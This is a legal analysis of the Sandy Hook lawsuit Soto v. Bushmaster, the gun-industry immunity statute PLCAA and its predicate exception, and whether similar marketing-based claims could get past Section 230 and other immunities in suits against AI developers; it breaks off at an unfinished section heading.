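# Soto v. Bushmaster and marketing claims as a way around immunity for AI developers

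## The Sandy Hook lawsuit, from the shooting to the settlement

*Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International* is a Connecticut lawsuit over the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The families of nine victims sued the companies that had made and sold the killer's rifle. A federal statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 (PLCAA), bars most suits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with their products, and few observers thought the families were likely to win. But in March 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court let them pursue one claim, that the manufacturer had advertised the rifle for illegal attacks. The case settled without a trial in February 2022, when four insurers of the manufacturer, Remington, agreed to pay $73 million.

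The case matters outside gun law because the families found a way past a legal immunity, and AI developers may have immunities of their own. One possible source is Section 230, a 1996 US law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. A website is therefore generally not liable for a user's defamatory post, but whether the same protection covers text written by a company's own AI system is contested. Another is a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as following a prescribed safety procedure. If a company can lose these protections because of how it advertises its product, people harmed by the product may be able to sue when they otherwise could not.

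### The shooting and the rifle

On the morning of December 14, 2012, Adam Lanza, who was twenty, killed his mother at their home in Newtown, Connecticut. He then drove to Sandy Hook Elementary School with a Bushmaster XM15-E2S rifle and ten 30-round magazines. In 264 seconds he fired at least 154 rounds, killing twenty first-graders and six staff members and wounding two more people, according to Justice Palmer's majority opinion in *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC* (2019). As police arrived, he shot himself with a handgun.

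The XM15-E2S is Remington's version of the AR-15, a semiautomatic rifle that closely resembles the US Army's M16. Remington sold the rifle used in the shooting to a distributor, Camfour, which sold it to Riverview, a gun shop in East Windsor. In March 2010, Riverview legally sold it to Lanza's mother. Her son was seventeen and hoped to join the Army Rangers, and the families alleged that she bought the rifle to give to him or share with him. None of the three businesses had dealt with Lanza himself.

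In December 2014 the administrators of nine victims' estates, those of five children and four adults, sued all three under Connecticut's wrongful death statute.

### Why Congress protected gun companies

PLCAA was a response to earlier lawsuits. The political scientist Robert Spitzer, in *The Sandy Hook-Remington Settlement*, traces them to tobacco litigation, in which cigarette companies agreed in 1998 to pay more than $200 billion, partly for marketing to children. In 1999 a Brooklyn jury awarded damages against several gun manufacturers for negligent marketing and distribution. The companies got the verdict overturned on appeal, but it encouraged more suits, and the National Rifle Association made federal protection its top legislative priority. Cities filed dozens of the suits, according to Everytown's *Newly Uncovered Documents Reveal NRA's Behind-the-Scenes Efforts to Create Sweeping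 Legal Protections* (2024).

Supporters in Congress called the suits frivolous and warned that they could bankrupt the industry. Senator Larry Craig, the bill's author, argued that a gunmaker should not be held responsible for a shooting any more than a hardware store should be for a crime committed with a kitchen knife it sold. Everytown Law's *Special Topic*, a guide to PLCAA's history for lawyers who sue gun companies, includes the opponents' speeches. Senator Ted Kennedy denied that the industry was close to bankruptcy. Representative Chris Van Hollen cited a letter from law professors and objected that no other industry had such immunity for the foreseeable results of its own negligence. Senator Jack Reed asked what reason a dealer or manufacturer with that immunity would have to act carefully.

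Supporters usually answered that the bill protected only the innocent. Senator Jon Kyl assured colleagues that it would not stop anyone from suing a manufacturer whose conduct broke the law. Fourteen years later, the Connecticut Supreme Court majority gave considerable weight to such assurances.

### The bar and its exceptions

PLCAA forbids anyone to bring a "qualified civil liability action" in a federal or state court. The definition of that phrase, in the U.S. Code, takes in nearly any civil or administrative proceeding against a maker or seller of guns or ammunition, or against a trade association, that results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of the product. Congress then took six kinds of proceeding out of the definition:

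- a suit against a person convicted of transferring a gun for use in certain crimes, brought by someone whom the crime directly harmed
- a suit against a seller for negligent entrustment (supplying a gun to someone the seller knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it) or for negligence per se (negligence that consists in breaking a safety law)
- a suit over a company's own knowing violation of a statute on sales or marketing
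- a suit for breach of contract or warranty
- a suit over a defect in design or manufacture
- a proceeding by the US Attorney General to enforce federal gun laws

The families' case came to depend on the exception for statutory violations. It applies where a manufacturer or seller "knowingly violated a State or Federal statute" that was "applicable to the sale or marketing" of the gun, and the violation was "a proximate cause of the harm for which relief is ...". Lawyers call it the predicate exception because the plaintiff must first identify another statute, the predicate, that the company broke. A wrong is a proximate cause of an injury if the two are connected closely enough for the wrongdoer to owe damages.

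In the exception for defective products, Congress added that if someone fires the gun in a deliberate criminal act, that act counts as the *sole* proximate cause of the injury. This all but rules out a design-defect suit after a mass shooting. The predicate exception has no such sentence and requires only that the violation be *a* proximate cause, so a company's violation and a murderer's crime can both qualify. Congress also gave two examples of violations that count, falsifying required sales records and helping to sell a gun to someone who may not legally have one. Both concern gun sales. The Connecticut justices would divide over whether a statute about commerce in general could also be "applicable to" the marketing of guns.

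The families chose a general statute, the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), which the legislature passed in 1973 and modeled on the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. CUTPA is an unfair-practices law, a type of state statute that forbids unfair or deceptive acts in trade and that the state, and often private plaintiffs, can enforce. Such laws cover deceptive marketing, which is advertising that misleads buyers about a product, for example about how safe it is. The families instead alleged what the court called wrongful marketing, which is advertising that encourages an illegal or dangerous use, whether or not it contains a false statement.

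### Two theories of what Remington did wrong

The complaint rested on two theories. The first was that selling the rifle to civilians was itself wrongful. The families argued that the AR-15 is a military weapon, badly suited to self-defense or recreation, that it had become the weapon of choice for mass shootings, and that the defendants knew this and sold it anyway. They claimed the sales were both negligent entrustment and an unfair trade practice.

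The families' other theory concerned the advertising and would have applied even if every sale was lawful. They alleged that the defendants promoted the rifle for civilians to use in offensive, military-style missions against their enemies, and that Remington's catalogs offered civilian rifles as "the ultimate combat weapons system". One advertisement showed a close-up of an AR-15 beside the words "Forces of opposition, bow down. You are single-handedly outnumbered." Another, which the families' lawyer later showed to reporters, read "Consider Your Man Card Reissued".

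To connect the advertisements to the deaths, the families alleged that Lanza had dreamed since childhood of joining the Rangers, which made him susceptible to military imagery. They said he had other weapons within reach that morning, including at least three handguns, a shotgun and two bolt-action rifles, and chose the XM15-E2S partly for its association with the armed forces. They also said he played shooting games that featured variants of the rifle and used a reloading technique from them at the school. The families contended that the attack, if it had happened at all, would have killed fewer people with a different gun, so they did not have to show that the marketing caused Lanza to attack. Their claim is easier to believe than the claim that an advertisement made him a murderer, but it would still have required evidence about what he saw and why he chose that rifle, which would have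 been hard to obtain because he was dead.

### Dismissal, revival and settlement

The courts spent the first years of the case deciding whether it could proceed. In July 2016 Remington was asking the trial judge, Barbara Bellis, to keep its company records from public view, according to Connecticut Public's *Judge in Sandy Hook Shooting Case Hears Arguments* (2016). Later that year Bellis threw out the whole complaint. She found no negligent entrustment, because nobody in the chain of sales had specific reason to think the next buyer would misuse the rifle. She rejected the CUTPA claims because the families had never had a business relationship with the defendants.

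In March 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court partly reversed the trial judge by four votes to three. It agreed with her about negligent entrustment and held that the families had waited too long to claim that selling the rifle to civilians was an unfair trade practice. But it ruled that they could sue under CUTPA over the advertising, and that a CUTPA violation could trigger PLCAA's exception. The dissenters would have limited the exception to violations of statutes specifically about guns.

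The ruling allowed the families to continue their lawsuit. The defendants had filed a motion to strike, which asks a court to end a case because the complaint would fail even if everything in it were true, so the justices had to assume the allegations were true. They did not decide what the advertisements meant or whether Lanza had ever seen one. Palmer wrote that "it falls to a jury" to decide whether the promotion was illegal and whether the defendants bore any fault for the killings.

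Remington asked the US Supreme Court to intervene, but the justices declined in November 2019, and the families continued collecting documents and testimony. Remington filed for bankruptcy twice, the second time in 2020, and several buyers divided up its assets. Dave Collins (2022), in *Sandy Hook families settle for $73 million with gun maker Remington*, attributed the company's decline partly to lawsuits and retail restrictions after the shooting. Spitzer thinks the causes were older and lay mostly with Cerberus, the private equity firm that bought Remington in 2007.

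The families received a $33 million offer in July 2021. Their law firm, Koskoff Koskoff & Bieder, described it as Remington's, while Courthouse News' *Sandy Hook families settle suit with AR-15 gun maker* attributed it to two of the four insurers. The firm explained in *Landmark Case Opens Path to Future Suits against Gunmakers for Mass Shootings* that the families refused because they wanted more documents and depositions first, and wanted the insurers to pay out everything the policies covered.

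The lawsuit settled on February 15, 2022 for $73 million, the largest payout by a gun company up to then, and Remington admitted no liability. Ironshore, James River, ACE and North American Capacity paid the money, and a federal bankruptcy court in Alabama approved the payments. The amount was what remained under the insurers' policies and had little to do with the merits of the case. *4 Insurers, 5 Policies to Pay $73M Sandy Hook Settlement Against Gunmaker* (Andrew Simpson, 2022) gives the calculation from the court's papers. The five policies had combined limits of $76 million, but James River had already paid $2.5 million on another claim and had to hold back $500,000 for a third, which left $73 million.

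The settlement amount is a poor guide to what a jury would have done. The bankrupt company's insurers chose to pay their policy limits rather than risk a trial, which is some evidence that they took the claim seriously. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade group, insisted that the defense could have won because the families "never produced any evidence" that Bushmaster's advertising influenced either the mother's purchase or the son's crime. Spitzer, who regards the settlement as a landmark, also thought that a verdict for the families was far from certain and that there was a real possibility of reversal on appeal. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the advertising was unlawful or whether it caused any of the deaths.

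### The documents

The families' lawyer, Josh Koskoff, had told the other side "No documents, no deal", and the settlement allowed the families to publish thousands of pages of Remington's internal papers. The week of the settlement, Koskoff expected that preparing the papers would take weeks, according to KSL's *After $73M win, Sandy Hook families zero in on gun marketing*. It took far longer, and only parts of them have been published.

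The first appeared in September 2023, in Michael Steinberger's New York Times Magazine profile of Koskoff. *New Remington Settlement Details Emerge*, on Everytown's website The Smoking Gun, relays the main disclosure. Koskoff deposed George Kollitides, a former chief executive of Remington's parent company, in November 2021, four months after the families had turned down the $33 million. He asked whether Kollitides would keep marketing the rifles if someone used one in a shooting every day, and Kollitides replied, "It would be full steam ahead."

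A second batch of documents, which the Wall Street Journal reported on that autumn, dealt with video games. PC Gamer's *How one gun company partnered with Call of Duty* recounts that Remington, in an undated memo on "Gaming Strategy", described games as a primary way for "young potential shooters" to encounter firearms. Remington had signed a deal in 2009 to put one of its rifles into a Call of Duty game. The memo and the deal support the allegation that Remington courted young people. They are weaker evidence about Sandy Hook, because the deal was for a different model from the one used in the shooting, the Adaptive Combat Rifle, which Remington later dropped for poor sales.

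Koskoff promised to release more within weeks, but no complete release seems to have followed. When the University of California, San Francisco opened the first public archive of gun-industry records in August 2026, it started with 694 documents from Fleet Farm, a Midwestern retailer (UCSF, 2026). Minnesota had sued Fleet Farm over sales to straw buyers, people who buy guns on behalf of others. Most of the evidence that might have shown how Remington's marketing influenced its audience is therefore still not public.

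### From guns to AI

To get from this case to a suit against an AI developer, a plaintiff's lawyer would have to defend four premises.

1. An immunity law leaves room for some claims that rest on the company's own violation of a statute. PLCAA does so in express words.
2. Promoting a dangerous use of a product can be such a violation. Four Connecticut justices held that it can, under CUTPA, where the use is also illegal.
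3. A plaintiff can show that the promotion caused the harm. The Sandy Hook families alleged this and settled before they had to prove it.
4. The laws that protect AI developers, whether Section 230 or a future safe harbor, leave similar room. That depends on the wording of those laws, and no ruling about guns can settle it.

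## Why the marketing claim survived, and what later courts have done with it

The families had to show first that Connecticut law recognized their claim, and then that the federal statute, PLCAA, did not bar it. The justices disagreed only about how to read PLCAA. Chief Justice Robinson, writing for the three dissenters, accepted the majority's account of the facts and assumed, without deciding, that CUTPA covers personal injuries.

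### What Connecticut law allowed

Negligent entrustment goes back at least to an 1816 English case in which a man sent a young girl to fetch a loaded gun and a child was shot. The claim failed under the usual test because nobody alleged that Lanza's mother was likely to misuse the rifle. The families proposed a looser test, requiring only that the rifle could foreseeably reach someone dangerous. They argued that it could, because Remington marketed to young men and parents share guns with their sons. Palmer replied that this test would make every commercial sale of an assault weapon to a civilian negligent.

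The families' other challenge to the sale itself, that it was an unfair trade practice, failed because they sued more than four years after the last sale and CUTPA allows only three. The trial judge had applied the longer deadlines in the wrongful death statute, but the Supreme Court held that a wrongful death claim is subject to the same restrictions, including the deadline, as the claim the victim could have brought. In a footnote, the court added that the sale theory would have failed anyway under PLCAA, the state's product liability law, or both.

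The marketing claim narrowly met the deadline for suing. The complaint gave no dates for the advertisements, but its allegations were mostly in the present tense, and it alleged that Lanza chose the rifle on the morning of the attack partly for its advertised link with the military. The court generously read these allegations as claiming that the campaign was still running. Remington could still try to prove that it had done no such marketing in the three years before the shooting.

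Remington also argued that the marketing claim was really a product liability claim, which the families could bring only under the state's product liability statute. The court disagreed because the families objected to what Remington had encouraged people to do with the rifle, and had alleged neither a defect in it nor a missing warning.

The court had to decide whether people who had bought nothing from Remington could sue under CUTPA, a consumer law. In 1973 CUTPA allowed private suits only by buyers and lessees. The legislature extended the right in 1975 to "any person" who loses money or property through a prohibited practice, and in 1979 it deleted the separate reference to buyers. Palmer concluded that a plaintiff needs no business relationship with the defendant but must have suffered a direct injury. In 2001 the same court had rejected a suit by the city of Bridgeport, which wanted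 handgun companies to pay for policing and emergency services, because the city's losses were too remote. Palmer wrote that if the Sandy Hook plaintiffs, who represented the people Lanza shot, could not test the legality of the advertisements, no one could.

This part of the ruling depends on whom each kind of marketing hurts. Deceptive marketing mainly hurts buyers, who pay for something they would not otherwise have wanted. Wrongful marketing may hurt someone who had no part in the transaction. The court's example is a car commercial that shows risky stunts and warns viewers not to try them at home. A viewer may imitate the driving in a different make of car and hit a pedestrian, whose injury is the sort of harm that makes the commercial objectionable. This reasoning is less helpful to a bystander whose complaint is that a company lied to its customers. Palmer did not rule out such a suit,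 but he left open whether other plaintiffs without a business relationship might lack the right to sue.

The court also held, for the first time, that CUTPA allows damages for bodily injury, at least where wrongful advertising directly causes it. The statute requires an "ascertainable loss of money or property" before anyone may sue, and Remington argued that damages must therefore be financial too. The majority read this as a requirement for suing, not a limit on the kind of damages a plaintiff could recover. It drew on decades of work by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose interpretations guide Connecticut courts. The FTC had acted against advertisements that showed children using hairdryers beside a full sink or cooking without close supervision. In 1999 it settled with the beer company Beck's over commercials that showed young adults drinking on a sailboat.

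Connecticut's standard for unfairness was also generous to plaintiffs. The state still used the FTC's old "cigarette rule", under which courts consider, among other things, whether a practice is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous". Federal law has since moved to a stricter test, under which the practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Palmer thought the families' allegations would meet that test too, but left Remington free to argue about the standard later. In a state whose unfair-practices law protects only buyers, or forbids only deception, the families might have had no claim even without PLCAA.

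### Whether CUTPA is "applicable to" gun marketing

CUTPA does not mention guns, so the federal question was whether it is nonetheless "applicable to the sale or marketing" of them, as the predicate exception requires. The main dictionary meaning of "applicable" is "capable of being applied", which CUTPA plainly meets. The majority added that Congress has written "directly applicable" or "specifically and exclusively applicable" in other statutes when it wanted a narrower meaning.

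Robinson conceded that this was a reasonable reading. He found another equally reasonable, because *Black's Law Dictionary* defines the word, when applied to laws, as "having direct relevance". Remington used the same definition when it asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. The dictionaries do not settle much, because the families could use this definition too. *Brief in Opposition* (Koskoff, Sterling and colleagues, 2019), their answer to Remington's request, argued that CUTPA is directly relevant because a gun seller in Connecticut has to consult it to know what advertising is lawful.

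The majority's better argument rested on the word "marketing". When Congress passed PLCAA in 2005, no federal statute dealt specifically with gun advertising, and the few state laws that did covered small matters such as newspaper advertisements for machine guns. An exception for violations of marketing laws would therefore have covered almost nothing unless Congress meant to include general advertising laws, chiefly the FTC Act and its state counterparts. The majority cited cases in which regulators and courts had already used such laws against gun sellers.

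Robinson found those cases unpersuasive. One Connecticut case was a business dispute over a dealer's failure to convert three semiautomatic rifles to fully automatic ones. In another, brought by Bridgeport, the court never reached the merits. He wrote that no one had used an unfair-practices law to make a gun manufacturer pay the victims of a crime, so the families' claim was the kind of novelty that Congress had set out to stop. He was probably right that the claim was new, but that does not explain which marketing laws Congress had in mind.

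The majority and Robinson also relied on different presumptions. Courts assume that Congress does not displace states' traditional powers unless it makes that purpose clear, and states have long regulated harmful advertising. The majority therefore resolved any doubt in the families' favor. Robinson agreed that this was a traditional state power but thought the majority had let one presumption outweigh the act's overall structure and purpose. He preferred the rule that courts read exceptions narrowly to preserve the general principle.

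Congress also included two examples in the exception, falsifying sales records and selling to people barred from having guns. The dissenters and Remington argued that a general phrase followed by specific examples should cover only similar things, which here meant laws about guns. Robinson argued, in effect, that Congress would have had no reason to list examples if any statute that could be applied to gun sales qualified.

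The majority answered with the history of the bill. Versions introduced in 2001 and 2003 contained the same general phrase but no examples. In 2002, two snipers terrorized the Washington area with a Bushmaster rifle that one of them had allegedly stolen from a dealer with lax inventory controls. Victims' families sued the dealer and obtained a $2.5 million settlement. Opponents of the bill said it would have blocked that suit, and the sponsors of the 2005 version pointed to the new examples to show that it would not. On the majority's account, Congress added the examples to answer a political attack, not to narrow the general phrase. This persuasively explains why the examples were added, although Robinson could fairly say that the sponsors' reassurances were all about gun-sale laws.

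Both opinions called the rest of the legislative record a mixed bag. Senator Orrin Hatch, who supported the bill, had complained of lawsuits "citing deceptive marketing or some other pretext". Senator Kennedy, who opposed it, had warned that it would protect companies that promoted military-style weapons for urban battle. Palmer also drew support from two 2005 bills, neither of which became law, to protect fast-food companies from obesity suits. They contained nearly the same exception, and a House committee report on one of them explained that state deceptive-practices laws would fall within it.

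### Would the exception swallow the rule?

Remington warned of "a flood of lawsuits across the country". If a statute as broad as CUTPA qualifies, a plaintiff's lawyer can describe almost any gun sale as unfair, and the immunity gives little protection. Robinson pressed this point with some force, asking why Congress would bar ordinary negligence suits in PLCAA but allow suits under CUTPA, which has a vaguer standard than negligence and allows punitive damages and attorney's fees. Senators had also refused to add an exception for gross negligence because they thought plaintiffs would allege it every time.

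The majority did not really deny the danger. It assumed that the exception could not cover every general law that a shooting might implicate, such as a public nuisance statute, and thought the families' challenge to all civilian sales would have failed for that reason. It allowed the marketing claim because the families accused one group of companies of promoting one line of rifles for illegal assaults. Koskoff and colleagues relied on this when they told the US Supreme Court that the ruling was narrow, adding that any state unhappy with the result could amend its statute.

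That is a real limit, but it comes from the facts of the claim, not from the word "applicable". The same statute would qualify for one theory but not for another, so trial judges must decide case by case what is specific enough. Palmer himself suggested that Congress might wish to clarify what it meant.

He also argued that if a gun company ran advertisements glorifying school shootings and a troubled young man acted on them, surely even the keenest sponsors of PLCAA would not have protected that company. Robinson was less sure. He thought the Congress of 2005 would not have made the company liable for "anything more than thoughts and prayers" unless the company had broken a law specifically about guns. Robinson made clear that he was not defending the policy, and he would have allowed a CUTPA suit that relied on a violation of a gun-specific law.

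### The earlier rulings in Beretta and Ileto

Two federal appeals courts had interpreted the exception before 2019, and both had thrown out the suits in front of them. In *New York v. Beretta* (2008), New York City accused gun companies of supplying legitimate buyers while knowing that some of the guns would end up in illegal markets. It relied on a state law against criminal nuisance. The Second Circuit, which covers New York and Connecticut, rejected the broad dictionary meaning of "applicable" but did not insist on statutes that mention guns. It accepted three kinds:

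- statutes that expressly regulate firearms
- statutes that courts have applied to the sale and marketing of firearms
- statutes that clearly "implicate the purchase and sale of firearms"

The nuisance law fell outside all three. The Connecticut majority placed CUTPA within the last two. Robinson thought the Second Circuit's reasoning supported a narrower rule than the one it announced, and declined to follow the announced rule.

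Robinson's dissent relied instead on *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), in which the Ninth Circuit dismissed negligence and nuisance claims under California's civil code, which puts the state's general tort law into statute. The judges held that Congress had meant to stop such claims whether or not a state had codified them. But they also rejected the gun companies' argument that a qualifying statute must concern guns exclusively. They referred to laws that regulate firearms *or* regulate sales and marketing, and expressed no view on any other statute. Koskoff and colleagues argued that CUTPA would pass this test because it regulates commercial conduct. *Ileto* is therefore weaker support for the dissent than it first appears, although the judges' hostility to open-ended standards is closer to Robinson's view than to Palmer's.

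Remington told the US Supreme Court that the lower courts were in conflict and asked it to decide whether the exception covers "broad, generally applicable state statutes" (SCOTUSblog, *Remington Arms Co. v. Soto*, 2019). The families replied that there was no conflict, and that the Court had no jurisdiction anyway because the lawsuit was unfinished. As is usual, the justices gave no reasons for declining to hear the case, and their refusal is not an endorsement of the Connecticut ruling.

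### Proving that the advertising mattered

Koskoff and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that PLCAA's application would ultimately depend on whether the families could prove a *knowing* violation that played a part in the deaths.

Palmer warned that it "may prove to be a Herculean task" to show either that the advertisements inspired the attack or that they only steered Lanza to a deadlier weapon. A jury could fairly easily accept that a different gun would have killed fewer people, since other judges had already found it plausible that less firepower means fewer casualties. It would be much harder to show that the advertising affected Lanza's choice. He was obsessed with the Army Rangers and might well have picked the rifle that looked like theirs even if Remington had never advertised.

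An older California case shows how such a claim can fail. In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), victims of a mass shooting sued the maker of a pistol it had advertised as having "excellent resistance to finger prints". The company won before trial, partly because there was no evidence that the gunman had seen the advertisements.

The Connecticut court also declined to consider the families' accusations that Remington aimed its marketing at unstable teenage boys and licensed its guns for violent video games, because the families had raised them in their briefs and at oral argument but had not set them out clearly in the complaint. The company's gaming memo, published later, therefore concerns a theory the court never ruled on.

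### Mexico's suit and later marketing cases

The US Supreme Court first interpreted the predicate exception in June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico accused American gun companies of aiding and abetting dealers who sold to traffickers supplying the drug cartels. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, held that PLCAA barred the suit. Mexico had alleged that the companies knew some dealers broke the law and did too little about it, but had not plausibly alleged that the companies joined in the crimes and wanted them to succeed. Mexico had also complained about the companies' marketing, including that of military-style rifles and of pistols with Spanish-language names. Kagan responded that many law-abiding people like those products too. She wrote that if Mexico's suit fit the exception, the exception would swallow most of the rule.

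The decision leaves *Soto* standing. Mexico argued that the manufacturers had helped other people break gun-sale laws, whereas the Sandy Hook families argued that Remington had itself broken a law on marketing. The Court did not decide whether a general unfair-practices law can qualify, or what proximate cause requires. Still, the reasoning should worry plaintiffs, because most gun advertising, including Remington's, can be read as an appeal to lawful buyers, and the justices seemed reluctant to allow a broad exception. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in a separate opinion that a "violation" may have to be established in an earlier proceeding before anyone can sue over it. If a majority adopted that view, plaintiffs could not bring a suit like *Soto*, which set out to prove the violation and the damages together.

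Some trial courts have let marketing claims proceed. In 2019 a federal judge in Nevada, who was bound by *Ileto*, held in *Prescott v. Slide Fire* that the state's deceptive-practices law could satisfy the exception. The case arose from the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, in which the gunman used bump stocks, devices that make a semiautomatic rifle fire much faster. In April 2025 an Illinois judge, Jorge Ortiz, refused to dismiss claims against Smith & Wesson over the 2022 shooting at a Fourth of July parade in Highland Park. The victims allege that the company broke Illinois consumer law by marketing its rifle to impulsive young men. As in *Soto*, both judges decided only whether the case could continue.

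In 2022, a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. Families from Uvalde sued the rifle's maker, Daniel Defense, in 2024, with Koskoff as one of their lawyers. They also sued Meta and Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, over how the gunman learned about the rifle. He bought it himself soon after turning eighteen, so his route from advertisement to purchase is easier to trace than that of Lanza, whose mother bought the rifle he used.

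### State laws written to fit the exception

Several states have tried to end the argument over "applicable" by passing statutes that name the gun industry. New York passed the first in July 2021. Its law forbids gun companies from knowingly or recklessly endangering the public through unlawful or unreasonable sales or marketing practices, and requires them to keep reasonable controls against illegal sales and use. New Jersey, Delaware, California and Illinois were among the states that followed, and Connecticut passed its own law in 2025. These statutes meet Robinson's main demand because they are specifically about guns. They answer his other complaint, that Congress wanted clear rules, less well because "reasonable" is about as open-ended as "unfair".

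The National Shooting Sports Foundation has challenged several of these laws. In 2023 the Third Circuit dismissed its challenge to New Jersey's law as premature because the state had not yet tried to enforce it. In July 2025 the Second Circuit upheld New York's law, holding that PLCAA does not preempt every application of it. Gun companies can still argue in a particular suit that the state has gone further than the exception allows.

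Laws that restrict advertising must also comply with the First Amendment. Palmer wrote in a footnote that the Constitution does not protect commercial speech that promotes illegal activity, as the families alleged Remington's ads did. In 2022, California banned gun marketing that would appeal to minors, even if it did not promote illegal activity. The Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that the ban was probably unconstitutional, since minors in California may lawfully use guns for hunting and target shooting under supervision.

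## Marketing claims against AI developers under Section 230

Few writers have applied *Soto* to AI, and the clearest attempt reads the ruling too broadly. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame for harm done through AI systems, recommends that courts treat how a system operates as evidence of how much risk its developer tolerated. It cites *Soto* to show that a gun company's liability can depend on whether its marketing and product design foreseeably promoted illegal uses. But the Connecticut court allowed only the advertising claim, which it distinguished from product liability. The case therefore gives little support to a claim about how a developer built its model.

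*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) also compares AI developers with gun sellers, but mostly to argue for restraint. Courts have generally refused to make gun sellers pay for shootings without proof of fault, reasoning that the danger lies in the gun's misuse, not its sale. Ramakrishnan thinks a no-fault rule for dangerous AI capabilities would conflict with those precedents. Victims could still sue a developer for negligence, such as carelessly entrusting a highly dangerous model to someone.

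No court seems to have relied on *Soto* in an AI case, so the argument that marketing claims could reach AI developers is mostly an inference from lawsuits brought on other grounds.

### How Section 230 differs from PLCAA

The Sandy Hook families got past PLCAA through its predicate exception, but Section 230 has no equivalent. Section 230 exempts some laws, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law, but not unfair-practices laws. States may enforce their own laws only to the extent that those laws are consistent with the section. The Connecticut court's reading of "applicable" therefore does not help a plaintiff against a Section 230 defense.

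Section 230 covers less than PLCAA to begin with, because it applies only to information that somebody else provided. A plaintiff does not need an exception if the company itself provided the information, or if the claim does not depend on treating the company as a publisher.

### AI output as the company's own content

Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for information that it was "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing. In March 2026 a federal judge in California applied that rule to generative AI in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*. The plaintiffs blamed Meta for an investment scam advertised on its platforms and alleged that the scammers had made the advertisements with Meta's AI tools. The judge refused to dismiss the claims under Section 230. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who criticize the ruling, quote the judge's example, in which scammers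 ask for an advertisement promising huge weekly returns and the tool adds a line about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck" with a "proven system". The judge said "it was all Meta", not the scammers, that came up with the added language.

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided the same day, Section 230 still covered AI tools that only make other people's advertisements more engaging. Baran and colleagues do not think generative tools should be treated differently, since they also work the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. They also think the judge went further than necessary, because finding that Meta had materially contributed to the advertisements would have been enough to defeat immunity. In their view, the plaintiffs would then still have had to prove that Meta knew about the fraud, whereas if Meta created the advertisements, a plaintiff suing for false advertising under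 federal law may not have to prove knowledge.

The judge's reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to a chatbot, because the company's system writes the answer and delivers it directly to the user. But *Bouck* does not bind other courts, and the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' account of Meta's tools was true.

If other courts agree with *Bouck*, people harmed by a chatbot's answers will not need a marketing claim to get past Section 230, because the section will not cover those answers. A marketing claim would then matter mainly where a product passes on other people's words, or where a future law protects developers from suits over output. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a safe harbor from tort suits over users' misuse of a model but would leave consumer-protection statutes in force.

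Courts used to dismiss suits over harmful algorithms early under Section 230, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* (Henson, 2026). Chatbot suits have mostly gone differently, and plaintiffs have often been able to avoid the Section 230 question. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's review of the early cases, found that many relied on negligence or product liability, and that courts had been willing to consider such claims without discussing Section 230.

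Section 230 has also protected defendants less in some social media suits. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child, rejecting defenses based on Section 230 and the First Amendment. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* cautions that the law will remain unsettled until appeals courts take up these questions, and that judges may treat chatbots differently from social media.

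### Claims that rest on the company's promises

The best precedent for suing over a company's own statements is *Estate of Bride v. Yolo*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2024. Yolo made an app for sending anonymous messages through Snapchat, and it promised users that it would ban harassers and reveal their identities. Carson Bride, who was sixteen, killed himself in 2020 after receiving abusive messages and trying to find out who had sent them. The court held that Section 230 barred the claims that the app's design was dangerous, because those claims were really about other users' messages. But it let the plaintiffs sue for misrepresentation, because that claim only sought to hold Yolo to its promise.

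A vague assurance of safety may not be enough to get a claim past Section 230. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a fifteen-year-old boy alleged that four men he met on a dating app had assaulted him. The app's operator had said it was designed to be safe and secure. The Ninth Circuit held that this statement was too general to count as a promise and that Section 230 barred the claim. An AI company that advertises "safety" in general terms is in much the same position as Grindr, while one that says its chatbot will alert parents when a child mentions suicide looks more like Yolo, which made a specific promise.

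Both cases were about deceptive marketing, whereas the Sandy Hook families alleged that marketing encouraged violence. The reasoning in *Bride* should extend to claims like theirs, because an advertisement is the company's own speech whether it deceives people or encourages violence, but the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide that.

### Garcia and the free-speech defense

Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to AI characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she sued the company, its founders and Google. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*

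The defendants argued that a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment, and that they could assert their users' right to receive it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on that ground, "at least for now", according to Payne's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025). Quinn Emanuel reported that Conway also put off any defense that depended on treating the companies as publishers. The following month the free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). In January 2026, however, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four similar cases. The settlement left open whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, and no jury decided whether the company had misled parents or children.

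A claim about advertising would avoid part of this dispute because, whatever courts decide about chatbots' output, the First Amendment does not protect commercial advertising that is misleading or promotes a crime. A company could still argue that the output caused the injury and that a court should not award damages for protected speech. That argument would be stronger if the advertisement was only loosely connected to what the chatbot wrote.

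### The Florida State University shooting

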